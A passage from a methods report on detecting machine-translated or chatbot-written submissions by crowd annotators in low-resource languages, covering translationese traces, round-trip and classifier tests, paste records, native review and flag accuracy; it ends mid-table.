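These results don't carry over to ranking long answers. Yoo and colleagues didn't test ranking, and their texts were single sentences or short passages. Each item also had a reference answer that depended on meaning, so an annotator could get full marks without noticing whether the writing was natural. The same is true of the product reviews in the Mechanical Turk experiment. In terms of the two-part reward, the study shows that learners can judge much of the content, but it doesn't measure b.

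A project short of native readers could reasonably ask learners to check whether an answer is accurate or follows the instructions. It should record these verdicts separately from overall preferences and note which tool the learners used. A dictionary is probably also safer because it keeps the annotator reading the original, where an advanced learner may notice clumsy sentences. The study did not test this.

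### Test pairs for judges

Judging through English leaves no trace in the answers, so a project has to test the judges. The most direct test is to mix in pairs of answers whose difference disappears in translation.

In some pairs, both answers mean the same thing but one is ungrammatical. A Zulu verb, for example, takes a prefix that agrees with the class of its subject noun. A wrong prefix is obvious to a fluent reader but often doesn't show in the English translation. In other pairs, the answers differ only in politeness, like the two messages about the grandmother.

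A third kind uses a sentence that translation tools get wrong, as with the Korean film review. The better answer can contain a local idiom that the tool turns into nonsense, while the other answer makes the same point in awkward language. A judge who reads only the English will tend to pick the wrong answer, which reveals more about how they chose than a guess would.

The pairs need some preparation:

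- At least two native speakers should independently agree on the better answer.
- The project should run each pair through the common translation tools and check that the English versions hide the difference, or reverse it in the third kind.
- The instructions for the whole task must say that language quality counts. Otherwise a fluent judge could reasonably treat two answers with the same content as equal.
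- Test pairs should resemble the other items in length and topic, so that judges don't read only those pairs with care.

One pair is weak evidence, since someone who sees no difference will still be right half the time. With 20 pairs of the first two kinds and a pass mark of 15, a guesser has about a 2% chance of passing, and a reader who agrees with the expected answer 90% of the time has about a 99% chance. But if honest readers agree with it only 75% of the time, about 38% of them will fail. A project should therefore try the pairs on trusted readers before using them to exclude anyone, and should talk to judges who fail.

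A judge can still pass by asking a chatbot which answer is more grammatical or polite, if the chatbot handles the language well. The pairs test whether the judge used information about the language, regardless of where it came from.

Time spent per item is weaker evidence. In the study by Yoo and colleagues, ten items took native speakers an average of 4.1 minutes, learners with translations 6.5 and learners with dictionaries 6.9. But native speakers were slower when the task was marking names, averaging 7.2 minutes compared with 5.8 for intermediate learners. A judge who reads English faster than Yoruba might also save time on long answers by translating them, since a browser can translate the page almost instantly.

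Decision times are more useful for finding judges who barely read the answers. Two 300-word answers take about three minutes to read at 200 words a minute, so a judge who regularly decides in 20 seconds has probably not read them properly in any language. For smaller differences, a project should compare judges on the same items and treat an unusual time only as a reason to give that judge more test pairs.

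## The traces machine translation leaves in a text

A machine-translated answer often contains traces of English, whereas a preference label contains no evidence of how the annotator reached it. The clearest trace is a mistake that makes sense only as a translation from English. Most other traces are acceptable constructions that the text uses more often than native writers do, and a single answer is usually too short to show this overuse.

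Some of the examples below come from translations supposedly made by hand. These examples show what English influence looks like, but do not prove that a machine caused it.

### Word order and literal phrases

English puts the verb between the subject and the object, while Nepali puts it last. *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) gives the example "We cultivate mangoes in our farm", which in Nepali reads, word for word, "We our in farm mango cultivation do". A translation that kept the English order would stand out immediately.

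A subtler trace is an order that the language allows but speakers use less often. Montalan, Layacan and colleagues (2025), in *Batayan*, describe this in Filipino, which has more than 80 million speakers but few digital resources. A Filipino sentence usually starts with the predicate, the part that makes a statement about the subject. Formal writing can put the subject first, followed by the particle "ay", which brings the sentence closer to English. Machine translations used this order unusually often. One of them concerned CCTV cameras that would "certainly send a strong signal":

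| Version | Filipino | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Ang CCTV ay tiyak na magpapadala ng malakas na hudyat | the CCTV (ay) surely will-send strong starting-signal |
| Native rewrite | Tiyak na maghahatid ang CCTV ng malakas na pahiwatig | surely will-bring the CCTV strong warning |

The machine translation also used a verb for sending objects from one place to another. The "ay" word order alone is weaker evidence, because Filipino scholars disagree about it. Some call it unnatural, while others argue that it helps connect sentences in longer texts. One such sentence is not a sign of machine translation, but an answer that uses the order in nearly every sentence is worth checking.

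A calque is a phrase translated word for word from another language. The photography term "rule of thirds" became "tuntunin ng mga sangkatlo", which has the same literal meaning but makes no sense to Filipino readers. Montalan and colleagues kept the English term instead. In other languages, a common mistake is to borrow an English word when a native term exists. Abdulmumin and colleagues found "pabamente" for "pavement" in Sepedi, a South African language whose own term is "tsela ya maoto".

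Newer systems still translate some phrases literally, though fewer than older systems did. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that idiomatic verb phrases still lowered the quality of GPT-5.1's translations from English into Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. Verbs with a particle, such as "give up", had almost no effect.

### Wrong word senses

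The Aya project's fish question, "Bleak or Weary", is the clearest example of a wrong word sense. In English, "bleak" is both an adjective and a fish. NLLB, the translation system the project used, translated the options into Spanish as "Desanimado o cansado" ("discouraged or tired"). No Spanish speaker writing a question about fish would offer those options, and the mistake makes sense only to someone who knows both meanings of the English word.

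The post-edited version that Singh and colleagues give, "Alburno o Cansado", still reads oddly. In English both options look like adjectives, which makes the question a little tricky. The Spanish version pairs the name of a fish with the word for "tired" for no apparent reason. Correcting the error removed the best evidence of translation, but the question is still not one a Spanish speaker would have written.

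Common words cause the same problem. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) describes a translation in which the "around" in "around here" became an Arabic word meaning "approximately". *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives an example in which police officers tell a suspect, "We could make you look clean". Both GPT-5 and an older system translated "clean" as "ren", which suggests a wash, when "fläckfri" ("spotless") would have carried the meaning.

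People make such mistakes too, as they did with "formally" and "formerly". Nko, a written standard for related West African languages, has different words for a political state and a state of health. *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) reports that human translators sometimes could not tell which one a sentence needed because they saw it without its context. A wrong sense is therefore good evidence that the text was translated from English, but weaker evidence that a machine translated it.

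### A smaller vocabulary

Translation systems tend to overuse the most common translation of a word. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three types of system on European Parliament proceedings and then had them translate the same text, which should have been easy. The most accurate system translated the English word "look" into Spanish as "mirar" 4,002 times and never as "ojeada" or "mirada", two nouns for a glance or a look.

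The systems also lost word forms. The word "présidente", a female president, appeared 1,490 times in the original French text and 617 times in the same system's translation. The plural "présidentes" appeared eight times in the original and never in the translation. This loss could do more damage in a language such as Zulu, where words take many forms, but Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested only English, French and Spanish.

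The gap in vocabulary variety between machine and human translations is shrinking as systems improve. Kunz and colleagues compared Swedish translations of 600 subtitle sentences. Distinct words made up 33.0% of all words in an older system's translations, 34.8% in GPT-5's and 35.0% in a human translator's. They chose sentences that the older system had translated awkwardly, which may exaggerate how far it fell short of the human translator.

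### Pronouns and connectives

A Swahili verb marks its subject, so "analala" alone means "she is sleeping" or "he is sleeping". *GrammaMT* (2024) puts the separate pronoun "yeye" in brackets because speakers can leave it out. English needs the pronoun, so a translation from English may use "yeye" repeatedly where a Swahili writer would use it only for emphasis.

That is an inference from Swahili grammar, but researchers have measured the effect in Chinese, which also lets writers drop pronouns. *Detecting Syntactic Features of Translated Chinese* (2018) found too many pronouns in translated text, mainly as subjects and possessives. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) noted that some language models overused the Chinese word for "we" when translating.

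Translations also tend to spell out links that the original left implicit, with connectives such as "besides" and "furthermore". *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) counted 461 such connectives in a collection of translated English, and 483 after a machine had translated the collection into another language and back. The increase is small, and chatbots use many connectives even when they write in English, so frequent connectives alone are weak evidence of machine translation.

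### Inconsistent formality

In Yoruba, "wọ́n ń bọ̀" and "ó ń bọ̀" can both mean "she is coming", but only the first is respectful enough for a grandmother. NLLB translates one sentence at a time, so it may refer to her as "wọ́n" in one sentence and "ó" in the next. A fluent speaker would rarely switch by accident, so such a switch is a reason to suspect machine translation.

Systems can also use the wrong level of formality throughout a text. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) cites research showing that conventional translation systems favour the level of formality most common in their training data. This is easier to correct in language models, by giving them a few examples. In the Arabic study, models that were supposed to write in a dialect slipped into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, sometimes for a few words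 and sometimes for the whole output. Educated Arabic speakers mix the two as well, so a reviewer has to judge whether the mixture suits the situation.

### Punctuation, names and special letters

Some traces are visible even to someone who cannot read the language. The Nko translators often found Arabic commas instead of Nko ones. A translation can also keep English conventions for capitalizing headings, ordering the parts of a date, and separating thousands and decimals.

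Names are harder to check. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the Zulu translation of a sentence about a protest in London rendered Whitehall as "Odongeni Olumhlophe", literally "at the white wall". The correct form, "e-Whitehall", keeps the name and adds a Zulu prefix. In the same set of translations, January appeared as "January", "uJanuwari" and "uMasingana", and Spain appeared both in English and as "Speyini". Several translators working separately could cause such inconsistency, but it is harder to explain within a single answer.

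Hausa uses the letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, but the published Hausa translations often had plain b, d and k instead. *How Good are Commercial Large Language Models on African Languages?* (2023) similarly found that ChatGPT sometimes left out the accents and dots of Yoruba. That was an early model, and missing marks are now poor evidence of machine translation. About 46% of Aya's users worked in a mobile browser, and people typing on a phone often leave out marks that are awkward to enter, so an honest Yoruba message typed in a hurry may well have fewer marks than a translated one.

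### Measuring the traces

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words and so score lower. The moving-average type-token ratio corrects for this by averaging the ratio over every run of, say, nine consecutive words.

Here are two invented Swahili messages about the grandmother's visit. The first is concise: "Bibi anakuja Jumamosi. Ataleta maembe na ndizi. Njooni mumsalimie." ("Grandmother is coming on Saturday. She will bring mangoes and bananas. Come and greet her.") The second follows English more closely: "Bibi yangu anakuja siku ya Jumamosi. Yeye ataleta maembe na yeye ataleta ndizi. Tafadhali njooni na mumsalimie yeye."

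| Message | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Moving average, nine words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English-like | 18 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The English-like message repeats "yeye" three times, and "ataleta" and "na" twice each. Correcting for length closes about a quarter of the gap.

Real texts show this less clearly. One of the sentences that Abdulmumin and colleagues corrected says that suits are standard business dress. The published Hausa version, which turns "suits" into "clothes of one colour", has 20 different words out of 22, a ratio of 0.91. The native speakers' correction has 23 out of 27, or 0.85. A moving average over 20 words gives 0.93 and 0.86. The bad translation therefore has the more varied vocabulary on both measures, although a single sentence is far too short for either to be reliable.

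A varied vocabulary does not rule out machine writing in longer texts either. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 texts by language models with 240 by people. The models' texts scored higher on the moving-average measure of vocabulary variety, at 43.0 against 38.5.

These ratios require only a program that splits text into words, but they are not comparable between languages. "I know them" is three words in Hausa ("Na san su") and one in Zulu ("Ngiyabazi"). Inconsistent spelling also distorts the ratios, because a word written once with ɗ and once with d counts as two words.

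Other measurements concern grammar. Translations often contain unusual proportions of function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, such as "the", "of" and "also". A speaker can list these words by hand. In Zulu, however, prefixes often take their place, and counting the prefixes requires a morphological analyser, a program that splits words into their meaningful parts. *Syntactic Transfer to Kyrgyz Using the Treebank Translation Method* (2024) warns that some low-resource languages have no such program.

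Part-of-speech sequences show word order. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the researcher counts how often each sequence of labels occurs. In Zarma, a language of Niger, the noun comes before the adjective, as in "boro beeri" ("big person"). *NSL-MT* (2025) uses deliberately wrong versions such as "beeri boro" to teach a translation system what to avoid. Many adjective-noun sequences in a Zarma text would suggest influence from a language such as English. But this method requires a tagger for the language, and *AfroMT* (2021) found none for the African languages it covered.

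Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word i | the words before it))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave each word. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. In an example from *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", which had a perplexity of 620.5. The more natural "improve the quality of life" had a perplexity of 27.6.

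Li and colleagues found that documents with higher perplexity tended to contain more wording that expert translators had marked as unnatural. They tested only English and Chinese output, and models have trained on a great deal of native text in both languages. In other languages, unnatural wording may instead have lower perplexity. Kunz and colleagues found that smaller models often gave the translated-sounding Swedish sentence a higher probability than the idiomatic one. This is probably a greater risk in Zulu or Sindhi, where models have trained on much less native writing.

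### How the research developed

The term "translationese" goes back to a 1986 study by Martin Gellerstam of Swedish novels translated from English. His classic example is "a silly thing happened", which translates literally as "en fånig sak hände". A Swedish writer would normally say "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). The literal version is not wrong, but such phrases were more common in the translated novels than in novels originally written in Swedish.

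In the 1990s Mona Baker proposed that some features of translations, such as simpler wording, appear regardless of the languages involved. Other scholars emphasised interference, meaning features carried over from the source language. By the mid-2000s computer programs could distinguish translated from original text, and in 2011 Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan showed that a program could also identify which language a text had been translated from.

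Vanmassenhove (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, later showed that the machine translation systems of the time used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, tested whether post-editing removes the traces of machine translation by comparing post-edited translations with ones that people had made from scratch. The texts were news and subtitles in six combinations of languages and datasets.

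In every combination, the post-edited text had a less varied vocabulary than the human translation, and the raw machine output was less varied still. Compared with the human translation, the type-token ratio was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in the post-edited text and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in the raw output. Editors restored some variety, but the machine's wording influenced what they wrote. The post-edited text also had a lower share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

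Toral notes that the comparison was not always fair. In the subtitle data, professionals did the post-editing while volunteers did some of the translating from scratch. Part of the news data had already been translated once, from Czech. The differences are also too small to show whether any single answer was post-edited. In an earlier study that he cites, translation students could not tell which news articles were post-edited, and neither could a program using 55 features.

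Language models still produce unnatural translations. Translators working with Li and colleagues marked unnatural passages in the output of several models, including GPT-4. On average, 45% of the English-to-Chinese documents and 51% of the German-to-English ones had such passages in more than a fifth of their text. Asking a model to translate naturally did not reliably help, but asking it to polish its finished translation did. In one comparison, polishing reduced the share of GPT-4's documents with this much unnatural text from 43% to 25%. An annotator can do the same with one extra request, so a text without obvious traces may still be a machine translation.

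### The August 2026 study of chatbots' own writing

In August 2026, Valentini and colleagues published a study of text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 wrote directly in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto.

For every language except Pashto, they collected European Parliament speeches, both by native speakers and in human translation, and cut them into passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave each model the opening sentence of a speech and asked it to continue. For Pashto, they used ten-sentence extracts from Pashto Wikipedia and from human translations of English Wikipedia, and asked the models to write the start of an article from its title.

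They compared the texts on these indicators:

- the type-token ratio
- the frequency of function words, pronouns and punctuation marks
- the average length of sentences and words
- part-of-speech sequences, and short patterns built around function words.

For each language, they trained a classifier on these indicators, using only human writing and human translations. The classifiers were 87.5% accurate on such texts for Pashto and more than 99% accurate for the other languages. They then used the classifiers to label what the models had written.

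The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages as translated, and 37.6% of Llama's. In Spanish the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. It also labelled some of the models' English as translated. When Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with more carefully selected speeches, the classifier labelled almost all of the English as native, but it still labelled German as translated more often than English.

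The classifier labeled Greek and Pashto passages "translated" less often than German and Spanish ones, although the models had far less Greek and Pashto text to learn from. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen fewer translations in Greek and Pashto, or that the flexible word order of both languages leaves less room for English patterns. They also warn that some of their "native" Pashto articles may be translations, which would make the classifier less reliable. The study therefore does not support a simple rule that chatbots sound more translated in languages with fewer resources.

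In German, "äußerst" ("extremely") was more common in translations, and "auch" ("also") was more common in native writing. The models mostly avoided overusing "äußerst", but their use of "auch" was closer to translators' than to native writers'. Few readers would notice a common word appearing slightly too rarely. Some other oddities were unrelated to translation. For example, Llama used the Spanish article "el" less than half as often as Gemini or human writers did.

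Native speakers also labelled 60 sentences in German and 60 in Spanish as translated or not, without knowing where the sentences came from. The German speaker marked none of Gemini's directly written sentences as translated and 37.5% of Llama's. In Spanish the figure was 28.6% for each model. The labellers mostly cited unusual words or word combinations as their reason.

These percentages probably come from very few sentences. The 60 sentences were spread over several kinds of text, and 37.5% would be three out of eight and 28.6% two out of seven. The labellers were also authors of the study, and they judged single sentences while the classifier had whole passages. The results suggest that people may miss traces that a program can count, but there are too few to establish this.

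Valentini and colleagues could not determine why the models write this way. The models may do part of their processing in something close to English, as other research suggests, or they may have learned the style from translated text in their training data. The prompts may also have contributed, since the opening sentences came from English speeches and the researchers used Google Translate to prepare the prompts in other languages. For German and Spanish, native speakers then rewrote the task description in their own words.

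An undeclared chatbot answer can carry the same traces as an undeclared machine translation. A reviewer who finds several of these traces can therefore report that the text shows English influence, but not that the annotator used a translation tool. If the project's rules forbid only machine translation, an annotator who had a chatbot write the answer could truthfully deny breaking them.

### What else produces the same signs

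Human translators leave many of the same traces. Li and colleagues also had their experts examine 500 examples from a translation model's training data. The data came from standard test sets and similar collections, where reference translations normally come from people. Unnatural wording made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones. An annotator who drafts in English and translates by hand may therefore submit text with the same features as a machine translation.

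Writing in a second language also resembles translation. *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) compared native writing, translations and texts by advanced second-language writers. A program could tell all three apart, but the second-language texts and the translations were closer to each other than either was to native writing. A native Sindhi speaker who went to school in English may also write Sindhi that follows English patterns, because they learned to write essays and explanations in English.

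Translation has strongly shaped the written standard of some languages. Their first widely printed book was often a translated Bible, and much of what people read in them today is translated news, official notices or software menus. Kunz and colleagues cite research showing that translations make up a large share of web text in low-resource languages, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues point to evidence that contact through translation can change a language. A Filipino writer who uses the "ay" order throughout a formal answer may be following what they learned at school.

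For these reasons, the fair comparison for a suspicious answer is a set of answers to similar prompts, written without translation tools by trusted speakers with a similar education, rather than a novel or a conversation. If those speakers also use many pronouns and formal constructions, these features are part of how people write such answers in that language, but a mistake like "Desanimado o cansado" would still stand out.

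## Testing whether a submission was machine-translated

No test reliably shows how an annotator produced a text. The tests that take the least effort run automatically on the text, while those that take the most need time from people who know the language. All of them miss some machine translation and flag some text that annotators wrote themselves, so a project needs to know how often a test's flags are correct before acting on them.

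### When the project has the English source

If the annotator's job was to translate a given English text, the project can run the same text through several translation systems and compare each result with the submission, using edit distance or n-gram overlap. Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. N-gram overlap counts the runs of n words that the two texts share.

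Suppose the English is "My grandmother is coming on Saturday" and a system translates it into Swahili as "Bibi yangu anakuja siku ya Jumamosi". Two annotators submit shorter versions:

| Submission | Edit distance from the machine's version | Two-word runs shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bibi yangu anakuja Jumamosi | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Nyanya atafika Jumamosi | 5 | 0 of 2 |

The first is much closer to the machine's version, but an honest translator could easily have written it. The comparison is useful only with many longer sentences.

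*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes an early version of FLORES+, gives a rule for detecting copied machine translation. The rule uses spBLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the runs of word pieces that two texts share. A sentence counts as a copy of system A's output if it scores above 50 against that output and more than 20 points lower against system B's. If only one system supports the language, a score above 50 is enough. When more than 10% of a set's sentences count as copies, the translators have to redo the set.

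The comparison with system B protects honest translators, because if a sentence has one obvious translation, both systems will probably produce it. The comparison also misses some copies. A sentence copied from A scores 100 against A, but if B's output is so similar that the sentence scores 85 against B, the rule does not flag it. If only one system supports a language, honest translators lose this protection.

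An annotator can evade the comparison by rewording the machine translation or using a system that the project did not check. Translation systems also change, so the project should save their output when it collects the submissions.

The larger problem is that most answers in preference data have no English source that the project can see. The project could ask popular chatbots the same question in English and compare machine translations of their replies with the submission, but chatbots word their replies differently each time, so only a close match would be strong evidence. A project can instead have every applicant translate a set sentence, as Yu and colleagues did on Mechanical Turk. This screens applicants but does not check their later work.

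### Translating into English and back

If the project doesn't have the source text, it can translate the submission into English and back and measure how much the text changes. Translation systems tend to change their own output less than they change human writing.

Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, give the example of an original English sentence from the European Parliament that ended "happy to present our viewpoint to you". After it was translated into French and back, it ended "pleased to present our point of view", and there were several other changes earlier in the sentence. Google's English translation of the French version of the original sentence was also translated into French and back, and only its first word changed, from "When" to "Once". On a scale where 1 means identical, the original's overlap with its back-translation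 was 0.41, and the machine translation's was 0.96.

A repeat of the test used 2,000 original English sentences and 2,000 that Google had translated from French. A classifier using the overlap scores was right up to 75% of the time when the sentences went through French, but only about 65% when they went through Spanish. Guessing would have been right half the time.

The choice of language for the round trip can even reverse the result. *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Google had translated a sentence from Russian into English. Translating into Russian and back changed one word of the machine translation, "tremendous" to "great", and made five changes to the human original. Going through German instead made six changes to the machine translation and four to the original.

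Their method therefore tries several systems and languages, picks the combination that changes the text least, and applies a classifier trained for that combination. On film reviews that Google had translated into Russian and back, accuracy was 90.2% when the training data came from the same system and language. It fell to between 67% and 73% when the system, the language or both differed. Accuracy also rose with length, from 83.3% for reviews of under ten words to 97.0% for those of 30 or more.

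For a Yoruba answer, English is the obvious language to try, but the project has to guess which translation system the submitter used. Both studies tested text in English, so their accuracy figures may not hold for Yoruba. A weak system may change even its own output a great deal, and a native message made up of standard greetings may come back unchanged. A submitter can also defeat the test by editing the translation. Before using the test, a project should measure how much it changes answers from trusted speakers.

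### Trained classifiers

Once trained on labelled examples, a classifier needs only the submission to judge whether it was machine-translated. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested classifiers in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, treating the last two as low-resource.

The English and Spanish data included 60,000 professionally translated sentences per language from European Union legislation. Four openly available systems translated the same source material to produce another 60,000. Three of them, Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, are general language models, and the fourth, NLLB-200-3.3B, is a dedicated translation system. Because the human and machine versions had the same content, the classifier could not succeed by recognising topics.

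The Swahili and Afrikaans datasets were much smaller. Each had 4,000 sentences from FLORES+, half translated by people and half by the same four systems. For each language, the researchers used 3,000 sentences for training, 500 for choosing the best version of the classifier and 500 for testing. They also tested on sentences from SMOL, the more conversational collection that Google commissioned.

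The classifiers were two multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, trained on single sentences and on passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of machine translations the classifier flagged, and the second is the share of human translations it flagged by mistake.

| Language and test set | Model | Single sentences: detected / false alarms | Passages: detected / false alarms |
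|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, FLORES+ | mDeBERTa | 70% / 38% | 75% / 29% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | XLM-R | 68% / 40% | 77% / 27% |
| Swahili, SMOL | mDeBERTa | 62% / 44% | 64% / 40% |
| Swahili, SMOL | XLM-R | 58% / 48% | 87% / 19% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | mDeBERTa | 72% / 38% | 98% / 4% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | XLM-R | 67% / 39% | 89% / 15% |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | mDeBERTa | 71% / 37% | 95% / 7% |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | XLM-R | 78% / 28% | 82% / 22% |

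The classifiers were not much better than guessing on single Swahili sentences. They did better on passages, especially in Afrikaans, but joining 500 sentences into passages probably leaves only 100 to 250 test items. A two-line message to the cousins would be too short to benefit from passage-level testing.

#### New topics and new systems

The English classifiers were trained on legislation and did badly on single sentences about medicine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on human and machine translations, fell from 66% to 52% for mDeBERTa and from 71% to 51% for XLM-R. Most of the drop came from human translations wrongly flagged as machine translations. Both models flagged about 40% of the human translations of legislation, but 63% and 67% of the medical ones. A project that trains a classifier on news and applies it to health questions could wrongly accuse many of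 its annotators of using machine translation.

In Swahili, moving from FLORES+ to SMOL lowered balanced accuracy on single sentences from 66% to 59% for mDeBERTa and from 64% to 55% for XLM-R. On passages, mDeBERTa's accuracy fell from 73% to 62%, but XLM-R's rose from 75% to 84%, so a project team cannot predict the effect of a new topic without testing it.

The researchers also tested English and Spanish translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose output was not in the training data. Detection was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than for the four systems used in training in every comparison. The researchers did not run this test in Swahili or Afrikaans, so the table shows only how well the classifiers detect systems they were trained on. The classifiers would probably do worse when an annotator uses a newer chatbot.

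Better translations can also be harder to detect. On passages, mDeBERTa detected 88% of the lowest-quality translations and 55% of the highest-quality ones, although XLM-R's detection rate hardly changed.

Asking a chatbot whether a person or a machine translated the text worked even worse. On the Swahili FLORES+ sentences, GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones as machine-translated. Claude and Gemini did about as well as chance. All three did better on SMOL, where Gemini had the highest detection rate, 46%, with a false-alarm rate of 23%. Giving the chatbots six labelled examples did not reliably help.

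#### Human translation is not native writing

A project collecting native answers needs to separate native writing from machine translation. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on human and machine translations, so nobody knows how often the classifiers would flag native writing as machine-translated. The rate could be lower than in the table, because native writing is free of translationese, or higher, because native writing is unfamiliar to the classifiers, as the medical sentences were.

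In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), classifiers trained to distinguish native writing from machine translation also recognised human translations. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81 in French and 0.85 in German. Such a classifier would therefore often flag text from an annotator who drafted in English and translated by hand.

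Valentini and colleagues left machine translation out of their training data so that their classifier would not learn patterns specific to one translation system. Its accuracy in Pashto is based on only 200 test texts and does not show how well it would detect machine translation submitted by an annotator.

A project with enough trusted speakers can build its own classifier. The speakers write answers to the project's prompts, and several systems translate English answers to the same prompts. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016) showed that differences of topic outweigh the signs of translation, so it is important that both sets of answers use the same prompts. The project should leave one system and one topic out of the training data and test the classifier on those.

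Web text is a poor substitute for answers written by native speakers. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) concludes that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. A classifier trained on web text as its native examples would therefore learn to label some machine translation as native.

### Typing and paste records

A project with its own writing interface can record whether annotators type their answers or paste them. Xu and Malkin (2026) did this for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, in surveys with 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Since 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, a single instance was weak evidence. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. They also counted anyone who admitted using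 a chatbot.

In the basic survey, this method flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. One person had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button in ChatGPT, and then deleted them. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so they could not calculate an error rate.

Annotators working in low-resource languages have additional innocent reasons to paste. They may write in another program because its keyboard has the right letters, or because their internet connection is unreliable. The *Uhura* project told its translators to work offline if possible. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a classifier labelled as machine-written 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text, compared with 9% of the others. Pasting is a reason to look more closely at a submission, but it shows only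 that the text came from somewhere else.

Someone who retypes a translation instead of pasting it leaves no paste record. Xu and Malkin doubted that people would do this, because it takes as long as answering the question. Their reasoning is less convincing for someone who cannot write the language, because copying a Zulu text letter by letter, for example, is easier than composing one.

Typing rhythm may reveal whether a submission was machine-translated, because people who compose their own answers pause to think and go back to revise. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which a classifier distinguished copying from original writing with over 95% accuracy. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) also reports a large difference between composing and transcribing, but the figures come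 from different datasets, so differences in people and tasks may explain part of it. Predictive text and dictation on a phone would also disturb the rhythm.

Blocking paste altogether can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were low-quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Another 14% of responses had no typing data, perhaps because participants had disabled the recording. At least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. Blocking paste would also shut out honest annotators who write offline.

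Annotators should know about any recording before they agree to it. The records can also help them, since a log of someone drafting and revising in Yoruba is good evidence that they wrote the answer.

### Blind review by native readers

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 native speakers of nine languages to identify text by chatbots. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%. It was close to 100% for several Chinese, Russian and Italian datasets, 79.7% for Kazakh Wikipedia articles, and near chance for short Arabic tweets (50.1%) and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles (50.7%).

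These conditions were favourable because the readers were students and researchers with experience of machine-written text, and they usually had to tell a human text from a chatbot text shown with it. A reviewer checking one submission has no such comparison. The study also did not cover translation. In the 2021 round-trip study, 14 people judged whether English film reviews were original or had been through a translation system, and were right 53.3% of the time.

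A project can test how well its reviewers detect machine translation by mixing the suspicious answers with answers from trusted speakers and known machine translations. Two reviewers should work separately, without seeing the submitters' names, and mark the phrases that seem translated. If they also mark many of the trusted answers, their other judgments are unreliable. Reviewers may mistake an unfamiliar dialect for bad translation, and they can miss machine translations that someone has edited to sound natural.

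In a team of three annotators, the two judging a colleague's submission may recognise that colleague's style and may gain work if the colleague leaves. An outside reader, perhaps a teacher or journalist who writes in the language, is a better choice.

### A short live conversation

A fluent speaker can call the annotator and talk for ten or fifteen minutes. The speaker might discuss one of the annotator's answers, ask for another way to say something, and finish with a short new prompt that the annotator answers in writing during the call.

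A call should expose most people who don't know the language, though researchers do not seem to have measured how accurately it does so. A fluent speaker who routinely translates from English will still pass. Someone could also get a friend to take the call, or hand over the account afterwards, as in the black market that AlgorithmWatch described.

Nervousness or a poor connection can make an honest annotator do badly in an interview. Many people also speak a language better than they write it, so the interviewer should judge speech and writing separately and let the annotator use their normal keyboard.

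### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common translation is among the submissions. Suppose a test detects 80% of translated answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones:

P(translated, given a flag) = (rate × 0.8) / (rate × 0.8 + (1 − rate) × 0.1)

The table applies this to 1,000 submissions, using the rates Yu and colleagues reported for Mechanical Turk workers with and without a language qualification.

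| Share translated | Translated answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
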